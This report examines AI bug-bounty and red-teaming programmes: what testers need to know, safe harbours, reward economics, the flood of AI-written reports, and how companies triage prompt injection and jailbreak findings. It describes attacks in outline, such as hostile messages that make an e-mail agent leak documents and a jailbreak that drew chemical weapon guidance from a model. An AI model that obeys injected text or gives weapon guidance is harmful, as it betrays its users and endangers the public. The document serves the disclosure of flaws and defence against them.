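Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, version, access route and user's location, which determines the local law. Most of the reporting systems in their survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. If a tester cannot identify the version, engineers may try her prompt on a different one and conclude that she was mistaken. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of online models usually cannot see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the company has changed the model.

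Testers also need to know the settings that connect a system's parts. While reading reports at DEF CON, the judges discovered that the system was easier to jailbreak than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software could have inserted a fixed refusal, but it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. Participants could not see this setting, so many of their reports were partly about how the organisers had connected the two models. A developer who tried to repair OLMo alone would have been working on the wrong part.

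A vague scope leads testers to spend weeks on failures the company won't accept, or to not report ones it wants to know about. Longpre and colleagues found that Google described four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its reward programme, and sent reports about harmful content to other channels. At OpenAI, more than one channel could cover the same flaw.

Publishing the rubric, the written criteria for accepting and rating reports, helps testers but is not enough. The DEF CON participants had three criteria from the beginning, but many could not tell what an acceptable report looked like until the judges had rejected a report. The organisers ended up running a help desk, and they doubt that the event would have worked without it. For online programmes, where testers and staff cannot talk in person, they recommend report templates and better documentation. Anthropic uses an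 internal rubric to grade answers in its bounty for biological risks. Participants know that more detailed and accurate answers earn more, but not how much more, so they cannot easily judge whether a partial result is worth further work.

### Known flaws and feared harms

Testers who do not know about earlier reports will repeat them. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public board of successful reports, and perhaps of unsuccessful ones. The board would give testers examples to follow and save judges from sorting out duplicates. They also want a permanent public database, similar to the one the US government keeps for software vulnerabilities.

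A company should also say which harms worry it most, because otherwise testers tend to look for the failures they already know. The vast majority of the DEF CON reports were about the content filter, and few participants examined everyday uses such as legal advice. The judges then had to decide for themselves what was harmful, though they could consult legal experts on the spot. Some answers were dangerous only if the user meant harm, and some pictures of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. If a company lacks the expertise to assess reports about a particular use, McGregor and colleagues advise it to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

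Listing the harms a company fears can narrow testers' search, as OpenAI's fixed questions can, so some companies leave the list open. Piao and colleagues report that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, states in its policy that its categories "are not exhaustive".

### An agent's permissions and a safe place to test

The same mistake can be harmless in a chatbot and serious in an agent. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot write a silly reply could make the e-mail assistant send private documents. Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injection unless it reached other users' privileged information, according to Cattell and colleagues. To meet a rule like that, a tester has to know what the assistant can read, whom it can write to and when it must ask the customer first. Without these details, she may report a harmless flaw or give up on one that could hurt someone.

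Outside testers also need somewhere to run their tests. An experiment on a live product may expose other people's data or disrupt the service, and the rules are often vague about how much risk is acceptable. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which could cover much ordinary testing. A separate copy with dummy accounts avoids the problem, provided it has the same safeguards as the real product. Anthropic gives accepted participants in its biology programme free access to a copy with the same model and filters as its most advanced product.

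Testers can also lack tools. Participants at DEF CON had limited ways to search for failures automatically, and no convenient way to label outputs as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues think a labelling tool would have improved the testing more than any other addition.

### What companies tell testers in practice

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how much of this companies publish. They took 264 vendors from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine AI categories, and looked for reporting policies in the standard security files on vendors' websites, on bounty platforms and through search engines. About 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent had an unpaid programme and 8 per cent gave only a contact, so 64 per cent had some way to receive reports.

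The researchers divided each policy into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rules of engagement and promised response times. Of the vendors in the sample, 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws. The share was 48 per cent among companies that provide models. The researchers coded 422 passages from the 48 vendors' policies by theme, and two of them separately coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. They also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the AI rules.

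The low acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 policies, of which eight excluded them and three accepted them. One of seven policies accepted reports of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and 10 of 22 accepted reports of harmful or insecure output. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other vendors excluded AI flaws because they regarded the behaviour as normal, saw no effect on security or could not reproduce the problem reliably.

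Policies that mentioned AI were generally more informative. Of these, 88 per cent defined which systems were in scope, compared with 49 per cent of the others, and 65 per cent promised a response time, compared with 31 per cent. Large developers with security teams probably account for much of this difference.

Few vendors accept reports about the kinds of AI failure that often reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents in the study, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the incident database relies heavily on press coverage and probably contains too many failures that journalists notice. Vendors may also accept reports that their policies do not cover. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention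 AI, but a tester who had read the policy would not have known that Cursor wanted such a report.

### Detail that also helps attackers

Criminals can read anything a company publishes for testers. McGregor and colleagues accept that disclosing flaws guides bad actors to weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. A thief can also use a description of an agent's permissions to judge whether it is worth attacking.

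One reply is that attackers can learn much of this by using the product, and ignore rules against trying. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that restrictions can discourage honest researchers from studying the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. Anthropic makes the related argument that responsibly publishing vulnerabilities in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers.

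These replies are convincing for intended behaviour, scope and most rubrics. An attacker learns little from being told that the filters should block ransomware. The replies are less convincing for unfixed flaws, since an attacker can use those immediately and a repair may have to wait for the next model. There is also a good case for keeping a set of dangerous biology questions private, because the questions themselves could point people towards harmful information.

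Companies can avoid this choice by telling vetted testers more than they tell the public. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that yields detailed information about biological threats. Anyone may apply, but only accepted participants see the questions, and they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been resolved. These rules protect the questions, but they also stop participants from telling other testers what has already worked.

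Governments' testing institutes have had deeper access. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, OpenAI gave it versions of its models without the usual refusals and let it read the safety monitor's reasoning. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its product, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response. A US government centre, CAISI, found two more in ChatGPT Agent, which in certain conditions let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. Its demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Nobody has compared these results with what equally skilled testers would have found with ordinary access, so it is hard to say how much the extra access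 helped. Such testing also depends on the companies' consent. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

The main drawback of vetting is that companies choose their own critics. Longpre and colleagues (2024) describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get access, while others might apply and hear nothing. They suggest letting universities, non-profit groups or public bodies decide who gets access. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for misuse by the people it admitted. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on data about Meta's users. Even under this arrangement, a developer could keep out critical organisations by choosing only a few partners.

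### Terms of service and the law

A tester with all the right information may still be breaking the rules. In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that finds jailbreaks, according to the safe-harbour paper. The companies could close a researcher's account, which she might also need for other work. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during good-faith research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, and the lost subscriptions can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars.

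Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or exceeds her authorisation. How this applies to a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave is legally complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Violating either law can also be a crime in some circumstances.

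Fear of punishment can delay a warning. Longpre and co-authors describe researchers who studied milder problems to stay out of trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues and, as they acknowledge, leaves out people whom the rules had deterred from doing any research. It shows that the problem exists, but not how many warnings companies have missed.

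### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two such commitments, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to bring claims under the two US laws and would waive terms of service that block the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. Under the technical commitment, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer independent review of access applications, an appeals process, and reinstatement for researchers suspended by mistake.

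In return, the researcher would test only the systems in scope, promptly report what she found, and avoid harming users or opening their data. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers by making protection depend on what a person does, which she must be able to justify afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would break the rules and get no protection. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence later. It is harder to apply to account suspensions, because staff who see a series of alarming requests have to decide quickly whether to cut the user off. The paper therefore proposes either approving researchers beforehand or giving them a fair appeal after a suspension.

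The paper also insists that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher could follow the rules and still not know whether she was protected. Generating certain images is illegal in some places even for a test, and only governments, not companies, can protect researchers from prosecution for it.

### Permissions granted by late 2026

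After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found its limits unclear. By 2025, safe harbours were fairly common among vendors whose policies mentioned AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67 per cent of those policies and 18 per cent of the others. But a clause may cover only conventional security. IBM (2025), for example, defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher testing a model for biased answers could not be sure that this definition covered her work.

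In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work. These commitments cover only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a travel company adopts the safe harbour for a chatbot built on another developer's model, a tester may still have to worry about that developer. In its guidance on security research, HackerOne advises people to ask before doing anything borderline.

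Governments have mostly offered outside testers encouragement. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, CyberScoop reports. This policy does not stop companies from suing, and its wording leaves unclear whether it covers research on bias or dangerous advice. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute called bounties for AI safeguards a potentially useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also suggested principles for running these bounties, Professional Security reports, but this advice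 gives testers no legal protection.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still treated a safe-harbour law as something for the future. Under conditions similar to those proposed in 2024, the law would protect people from both lawsuits and account suspensions if they could show that they had followed the rules. Companies can publish explicit permission to test and a promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation. Some have done so, but in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

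## Rewards and who takes part

Even with clear rules and a promise that nobody will sue, a tester has to decide whether the search is worth her time. A simple condition describes the choice. She takes part if

*p* × *R* × (1 − *d*) + *v* > *c*,

where *p* is her chance of making a valid finding, *R* is the reward, *d* is the chance that another person reported it first, *v* is the value to her of publication and reputation, and *c* is the cost of her time.

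If she has a 2 per cent chance of winning $25,000, and *d* and *v* are both zero, her expected reward is $500, or $12.50 an hour for a 40-hour search. Doubling the prize to $50,000, as OpenAI did for its biology bounty, raises that to $25 an hour. A one-in-five chance that somebody beats her to it would cut it to $20. These figures are illustrative, and *p* is a guess, because a tester has little to base it on when the model is new. A consultant who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would need a 16 per cent chance of winning the smaller prize, or an 8 per cent chance of winning the larger one, to break even.

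The same condition helps explain what people search for and how hard they try. A tester who can choose between several programmes will look for the kind of flaw that offers the highest expected reward for her time, and she will stop when the expected reward from another hour is no longer worth the effort. A non-disclosure agreement removes most of *v*, so a company that insists on one has to offer more money to attract the same person. According to Rethink Priorities, HackerOne's users have repeatedly said in surveys that learning new skills motivates them more than money. Leaderboards, feedback and the prospect of a job also keep people involved.

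Average earnings can hide how risky the work is. In the example, the tester has a 98 per cent chance of earning nothing for a week's work. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) compares bounty hunting to the St Petersburg lottery, a coin-tossing game whose expected winnings are unlimited because of rare, enormous payouts. Few people would pay much to play that game, and a large prize with a tiny chance of success may similarly attract fewer testers than its expected value suggests.

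### Four ways to pay

Most software bounties pay for each valid finding, and pay more for severe ones. Testers therefore have reason to look first for flaws that are quick to find and easy to prove. At DEF CON, for example, participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each. Testers paid per finding have little reason to look for failures that take weeks of measurement to establish, such as slightly worse advice for some groups of users, unless those pay much more.

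A prize for only the first success, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest, concentrates effort on one difficult target. It does not reward near misses or a second jailbreak that works differently, even though engineers who know only about the first may leave the second unfixed. Testers who believe a stronger rival is already competing may not try.

Economists have considered letting such a prize grow until someone claims it, to compensate for flaws becoming harder to find. Maillart and colleagues describe a version in which the reward rises steadily and goes only to the first person to report a flaw. A tester who has already found a flaw may then hold it back, and the company loses a day of lead time for each day she waits. If the reward stands at $1,000 and rises by $100 a day, she gains on average by waiting another day when the chance that someone else reports the flaw that day is below about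 9 per cent.

In a prize pool, the organiser fixes the total and divides it among the best entries. The cost is predictable, but every new entrant lowers the others' expected share. Rethink Priorities calculates that OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest offered about $7 per entry, which hardly justifies doing more than writing up something the entrant has already noticed. Pools also tend to have deadlines, so they miss failures that appear only after months of use.

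Grants pay for time whether or not the search succeeds. They suit a careful search that will probably find nothing, which no bounty would reward. OpenAI has funded security research this way and widened the scope of its grant programme in March 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*. However, the funder has to choose the projects, and so neglects people without a track record and failures it considers unlikely. A recipient also has little financial reason to persist through a difficult final week.

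Some designs combine these methods. In one variant, a tester agrees a price before she starts. She might offer to show that a model flatters users more or less depending on their apparent gender. She could still fail to find the effect, but she would no longer risk a panel finding it uninteresting. Levermore's design for invited testers would cover about $3,000 of each person's expenses and add prizes averaging $10,000 per person, with most of the money going to a few people.

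### Who signs up and who finds something

Levermore based his estimate of one participant for every $50 in prizes on HackerOne's yearly payouts divided by its registered accounts. The result was $142 per account in 2018, $63 in 2019, $67 in 2020 and $57 in 2021. He estimated the 2021 payout by splitting a combined figure of $130 million for 2021 and 2022, assuming that payouts grew steadily.

The larger problem is that the 2021 count of participants includes even someone who opened an account in 2018 and never came back. Fewer than 1 per cent of accounts had ever earned a cash prize. If that share applied in 2021, the million registered accounts included fewer than 10,000 winners, and the year's payouts averaged more than $5,700 per winner. The $50 figure is therefore a fair guide only to the cost of getting people to sign up, not of getting them to find anything.

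OpenAI's security bounty shows a similar gap between the number of participants and the number of rewards. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* puts participation at more than 4,500, while eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the programme had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025. Even if every reward had gone to a different person, only about one hacker in twenty would have received one, though the two counts may come from different dates.

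Skill explains part of this. In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 exercises in making AI systems misbehave. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one exercise and 72 solved them all. Almost every active entrant solved the easiest exercise, but only 74 solved the hardest. Only one of those 74 was among the 93 active entrants who solved fewer than ten exercises.

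This doesn't justify inviting only a few experts, because the contest organisers had planted the weaknesses themselves, whereas a real product may contain flaws that no expert would think to look for. A 2013 study of software bounties by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, quoted by Rethink Priorities, gives examples from Google's Chrome browser. Google had paid 31 awards for bugs it considered clever or novel, and one outsider's exploit led to a full review of part of the browser, which uncovered several more vulnerabilities. Finifter and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They also argue that bounties find vulnerabilities more cheaply than the alternatives.

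### Diminishing returns

Maillart and colleagues provide better evidence for using a crowd. They collected the dates and amounts of rewards in 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Findings were spread very unevenly among testers. In the upper part of the distribution, testers with ten times as many findings in a programme were about 43 times rarer. Yet even the most productive testers could not keep finding flaws in the same product indefinitely.

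The researchers measured this by ranking each tester's findings from first to *k*-th. Within a single programme, the probability of a *k*-th finding fell in proportion to *k* to the power −1.85, while the tester's cumulative reward rose as *k* to the power 1.40. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, was proportional to *k* to the power −0.45, so by the tenth finding it had fallen to about a third of its value at the first. Across all programmes together, the exponents were −1.05 and 1.24, so the expected payoff rose slowly. A tester can therefore expect to earn more by taking the findings that come easily to her in one programme and then moving to another.

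Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each person brings particular skills and habits, which expose certain flaws and not others. Once a tester has used them on a product, they have little left to try. If so, a company that wants more findings needs different people more than longer hours from the same ones. In their data, programmes with twice as many testers had slightly more than twice as many findings. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because a product with many flaws would attract more testers and also yield more findings.

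Programmes also produce fewer findings as they age. Findings typically peaked within weeks of launch, and the rate then fell roughly in proportion to the programme's age to the power −0.4, so a programme ten times as old would produce about 40 per cent as many findings a week. OpenAI's security bounty also started quickly, paying for 14 vulnerabilities on its first day in April 2023, about one-fifteenth of everything it rewarded in almost two years.

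New programmes worsen the decline in reports at existing ones. In the researchers' simplest statistical model, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing programme. There was weaker evidence that more generous new programmes had a larger effect. As more AI companies open bounties, they will to some extent compete for the same testers, so total searching will grow more slowly than the number of programmes.

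Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to focus on recruiting new testers rather than keeping those who have already done well. They also suggest publicising major updates and temporarily raising rewards when one comes out. For an AI developer, a model release is an obvious time to do this. Early warning also requires a burst of searching in the first weeks after a release.

### What a higher reward buys

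In July 2024 Google increased its main bounty's rewards, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The data covered 957 distinct bugs reported by 487 people. As a check, the researchers looked at two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

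The total number of bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37 per cent, but the statistical tests could not show that the higher rewards had caused this. The evidence was stronger for valuable bugs. Google received three more bugs a month in its most sensitive products, and the number of reports its reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The two unchanged programmes showed no significant increase in any type of bug.

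Economists measure such a response as an elasticity, here the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. For exceptional reports it was 1.34, so their number grew by a larger percentage than the reward. For bugs rated high or critical it was only 0.24, as Google paid 230 per cent more for each and received 55 per cent more of them. Its monthly bill for these severe bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000. Each additional one cost roughly $17,000, because Google also paid the higher rate for bugs that people would have reported anyway. That may still be good value for a flaw that would have let someone read millions of private e-mails.

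The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and established testers shifted towards more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that testers are either professionals, who earn much of their income from bounties and go where the pay is best, or incidental finders, who come across a flaw while using a product for something else. An incidental finder has already found the flaw, so *p* is high and *c* is little more than the time needed to write the report. Once the reward covers that time, a bigger one makes little difference.

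This suggests that large rewards for finding AI failures can get specialists to do difficult searches but will not bring in many more ordinary users, who may be the ones to notice that a chatbot gives bad advice in their language. The effect on specialists also depends on whether they think extra effort will be rewarded. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier Amazon Mechanical Turk experiment in which bonuses improved work only when people believed that the task rewarded effort.

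Google's experience is limited evidence because the monthly counts are small and the margin of error for exceptional reports runs from 0.36 to 5.39. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the productive newcomers may have left other companies' programmes. Google's gain would then partly be a loss to those companies, and the testers' move would make the public safer only to the extent that the flaws they found at Google were more dangerous than those they would have found elsewhere.

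### OpenAI's security rewards

OpenAI made a similar change to its security bounty on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average. In March 2025, the company had raised the maximum reward for exceptional findings from $20,000 to $100,000.

| Vulnerability | Earlier maximum | Base maximum from November 2026 | OpenAI's example with bonuses |
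|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex | $6,500 | $30,000 | $51,577, for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click |
| Exceptional | $100,000 | $100,000 | $171,925 |

Clubic notes that the amounts in the last column are illustrations, not actual payments. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that the bonuses multiply. A flaw in a recent feature multiplies the reward by 1.30 and a high-quality report multiplies it by 1.15, so $100,000 becomes $149,500 when both apply. A further factor of 1.15, which must be the bonus for the highest of five loyalty tiers, brings the total to $171,925. The new ranges also apply to reports still awaiting payment, and OpenAI will pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days.

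The bonus for recent features follows Maillart and colleagues' advice to concentrate searching on new products. The loyalty bonus contradicts their advice because it favours people who have already searched thoroughly. Google's results offer some support for the loyalty bonus, as established testers found many of the additional valuable bugs there. But a newcomer with a fresh approach would earn less than a veteran for the same report.

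All this money is for software vulnerabilities, not model behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty accepts some failures in behaviour, such as hostile text that takes control of an agent at least half the time. The e-mail assistant that forwards a payslip would probably belong there. If a flaw gives someone access to data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the security programme.

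OpenAI has increased its rewards for conventional security work, so testers who can do both now have more reason to choose it over testing how the company's models behave. Nobody has measured whether they do, but established testers at Google moved towards the targets whose rewards had risen most, so OpenAI's increase could draw some people away from testing model behaviour.

### Automated bounty hunters

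The results from Google and HackerOne come from people who searched mostly by hand. Since then, testers have begun using AI agents to find vulnerabilities and write the reports. In *Expanding Transparency*, an announcement about its bounty, Google said it had received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that reports were three times as long on average.

Automation lowers *c* in the participation condition, because an agent can search unattended. It can also raise *p* for the kinds of flaws that agents are good at finding. But when many people use similar tools on the same product, they are likely to find the same flaws, which raises *d*. If a tester's chance of being too late rises from 20 to 80 per cent, her expected reward falls by three-quarters. Google's figure is not enough to show how much *d* has changed, because it gives the number of duplicates but not the total number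 of reports.

A separate problem is that reports are cheap to write but slow to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool can produce a plausible report for $1, and one in a hundred such reports earns $500. Each report then earns $5 on average, so sending them is profitable. But if an engineer needs half an hour to check each one, the company spends 50 hours on every valid finding. Wang and colleagues describe an influx of "slop" in 2025, meaning poor reports written with AI tools, which at times pushed the load on reviewers to a critical level.

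Some programmes could not cope with the reports they received. The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bounty in January 2026 after a growing number of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic. Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, SecurityWeek reported. When a programme receives many unreliable reports, its reviewers may take longer to reach a serious warning.

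Companies are also using these tools. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, in an operation called Defense Factory, and Cathedral Systems' researchers use them in their work for the company. If this removes the flaws that agents find easily, outsiders with similar agents will have less to find. Human testers would then be most useful for failures that are hard to check automatically, including many failures of model behaviour. Wang and colleagues consider it unclear how much AI helps people find high-value bugs and how well it can help companies sort the reports.

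### Remedies

Companies have responded to poor reports mainly by changing what they pay for. OpenAI pays a 15 per cent quality bonus to testers who supply a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps engineers isolate and fix it. Its Safety Bug Bounty excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known. SecurityWeek reported that Google is restructuring its rewards to focus on complex errors in how programs handle memory. Google will also publish its better-paid reports so that people and their agents can learn from them. In 2016, Maillart and colleagues suggested that an overloaded programme could temporarily lower its rewards.

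A quality bonus is unlikely to stop the flood of worthless reports. It raises the reward for a good report, but a worthless one still earns nothing and takes almost no effort to send, so someone who sends a hundred in the hope of one success has no reason to stop. Strict rules about evidence should work better, at least where staff can run a report's demonstration automatically and reject the report if it fails. These rules are harder to apply to a chatbot that misbehaves one time in ten, because the demonstration in an honest report may also fail.

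Ending payment removes the reason for sending worthless reports, but also the main reason for professionals to search. The project would then depend on people who find flaws by chance and people who want the reputation. A company could instead require a small deposit and return it if the report was made in good faith. Professionals could treat the deposit as a business expense, but it might deter an ordinary user who has stumbled on a dangerous flaw and had not expected to be paid.

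## Checking reports and rating their severity

Staff triage each report by deciding whether the failure is in scope, whether they can reproduce it, whether someone else reported it first, how serious it is and what to pay. Under some proposals, testers could also appeal against the verdict. Triage and appeals both add to *C*, the time spent on checking, and a wrong verdict can add far more time than a slow one. If staff dismiss a serious flaw, it stays in the product until another person reports it or a criminal uses it.

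### The scope check

Suppose OpenAI makes the e-mail assistant, and the tester reports to its Safety Bug Bounty that a hostile message can make the assistant send a private document to a stranger. Staff would first compare her report with the scope OpenAI published in March 2026.

| Failure | Treatment |
|---|---|
| An outsider's text takes over a user's agent, which then does harm or leaks private information | Accepted if it works at least 50 per cent of the time |
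| An agent takes a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale | Accepted |
| An agent takes some other harmful action | Accepted if the harm is plausible and material |
| A model reveals proprietary information, for example about its reasoning | Accepted |
| A user evades a suspension or the controls against automated use | Accepted |
| A user reaches data or functions beyond her permissions | Belongs in the security programme |
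| Another flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy | Decided case by case |
| A jailbreak produces rude language or information that is easy to find | Excluded |

Her report fits the first row. OpenAI's safety and security teams share the triage and can move reports between the two programmes, so choosing the wrong form should not matter much.

The case-by-case rule is harder to satisfy because the tester has to identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps" as well as the flaw. Someone who cannot see how OpenAI trained the model often won't be able to suggest such steps. A serious flaw that needs work in a future model could therefore be out of scope.

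Some reports get no verdict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI). He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Staff may have read the report, but he had no way to find out.

### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

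Staff then try to reproduce the failure. In ordinary software this is often quick, because the same input to the same version usually gives the same result. Some bugs appear only intermittently, but engineers treat them as awkward exceptions.

A language model's answers to the same prompt normally vary, so it may refuse on one try and give dangerous advice on the next. The model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities, and most products leave some of that choice to chance. Business Standard, drawing on Microsoft's account of jailbreaks, notes that a prompt that fails once may give a different result when someone repeats or modifies it. Agents vary even more, since they may open a different web page or find new messages in the inbox, and one odd choice early on affects every later step.

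If a failure appears with probability *q* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| How often the failure appears | Chance of seeing it in 5 tries | Tries needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |

An engineer who tries a prompt five times will almost certainly confirm a failure that appears half the time. If the failure appears once in 100 tries, she will probably not see it and may conclude that the tester was mistaken.

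### The 50 per cent rule

OpenAI's threshold for hostile text that takes over an agent excludes a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, even if staff can confirm it. If a thief sends the same message to 100,000 people whose assistants read it, about 1,000 of them lose a private document at that rate. Another flaw might work every time but require a setting that only 500 customers use, which limits the harm to at most 500 people. The first flaw is more dangerous to the public, but only the second meets the threshold. The expected number of victims is the failure rate *q* multiplied by the number of people exposed, and the threshold depends only on *q*.

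An attacker can also repeat the attempt. Someone whose assistant reads 100 such messages has a 63 per cent chance of losing a document, unless somebody notices the failed attempts first.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from June 2026, argues that the threshold is far too high. It proposes lowering it sharply or even accepting a failure that appears only once, on the grounds that terrorists would need just one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. This example does not fit the rule very well, since OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme and handles biological risks in a separate one. The e-mail assistant is a better example, because a thief could profit from a low success rate without understanding why most attempts fail.

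There is still a reasonable case for the rule. If each run of an agent takes five minutes, five runs take 25 minutes and 299 runs take about 25 hours. When thousands of people try thousands of prompts, some will see a strange result that never recurs, and staff cannot investigate every one. It is also easier to confirm that a repair worked when the failure was frequent. If a flaw appeared half the time and ten runs after the repair are clean, the repair has very probably worked, but ten clean runs are almost no evidence of a repair if the flaw appeared once in 100 tries.

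The rule is also narrower than the post suggests, because OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hostile text that takes over an agent, not to every submission. The post also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. A tester with strong evidence of a one-in-100 leak might therefore get paid. But the announcement says this kind of report must meet the 50 per cent threshold, so she could easily decide not to send it.

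The threshold treats frequency and reproducibility as the same thing. A tester who runs an attack 1,000 times and records ten leaks has found a rare but real failure, with a true rate probably between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. OpenAI could ask for a complete log of the attempts, including the failures, and then consider the rate alongside the number of people exposed. This would shift much of the work of checking to the tester and favour people who can afford to run an agent 1,000 times.

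A threshold also needs a stated number of tries, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. If staff run an attack ten times and require at least five successes, a flaw with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent will miss the threshold about 38 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 40 per cent will meet it about 37 per cent of the time.

### Duplicates and payment

Staff also have to check whether the flaw is new. In ordinary software, two reports are usually duplicates if they come from the same mistake in the code. Engineers can rarely trace a model's behaviour to one faulty line, so it may be unclear whether two differently worded messages expose one flaw or two.

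A practical test for duplicates is whether the fix for the first report also stops the second attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples, so many reports could count as duplicates under this test. However, staff could not apply it until they had a fix, and the later reports might have helped them make it. Paying a small amount for a useful second example would be fairer than paying nothing.

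If the report passes these checks, OpenAI rates it and decides at its discretion whether to pay a reward and how much. The maximum is $7,500, for a consistently reproducible, high-severity problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

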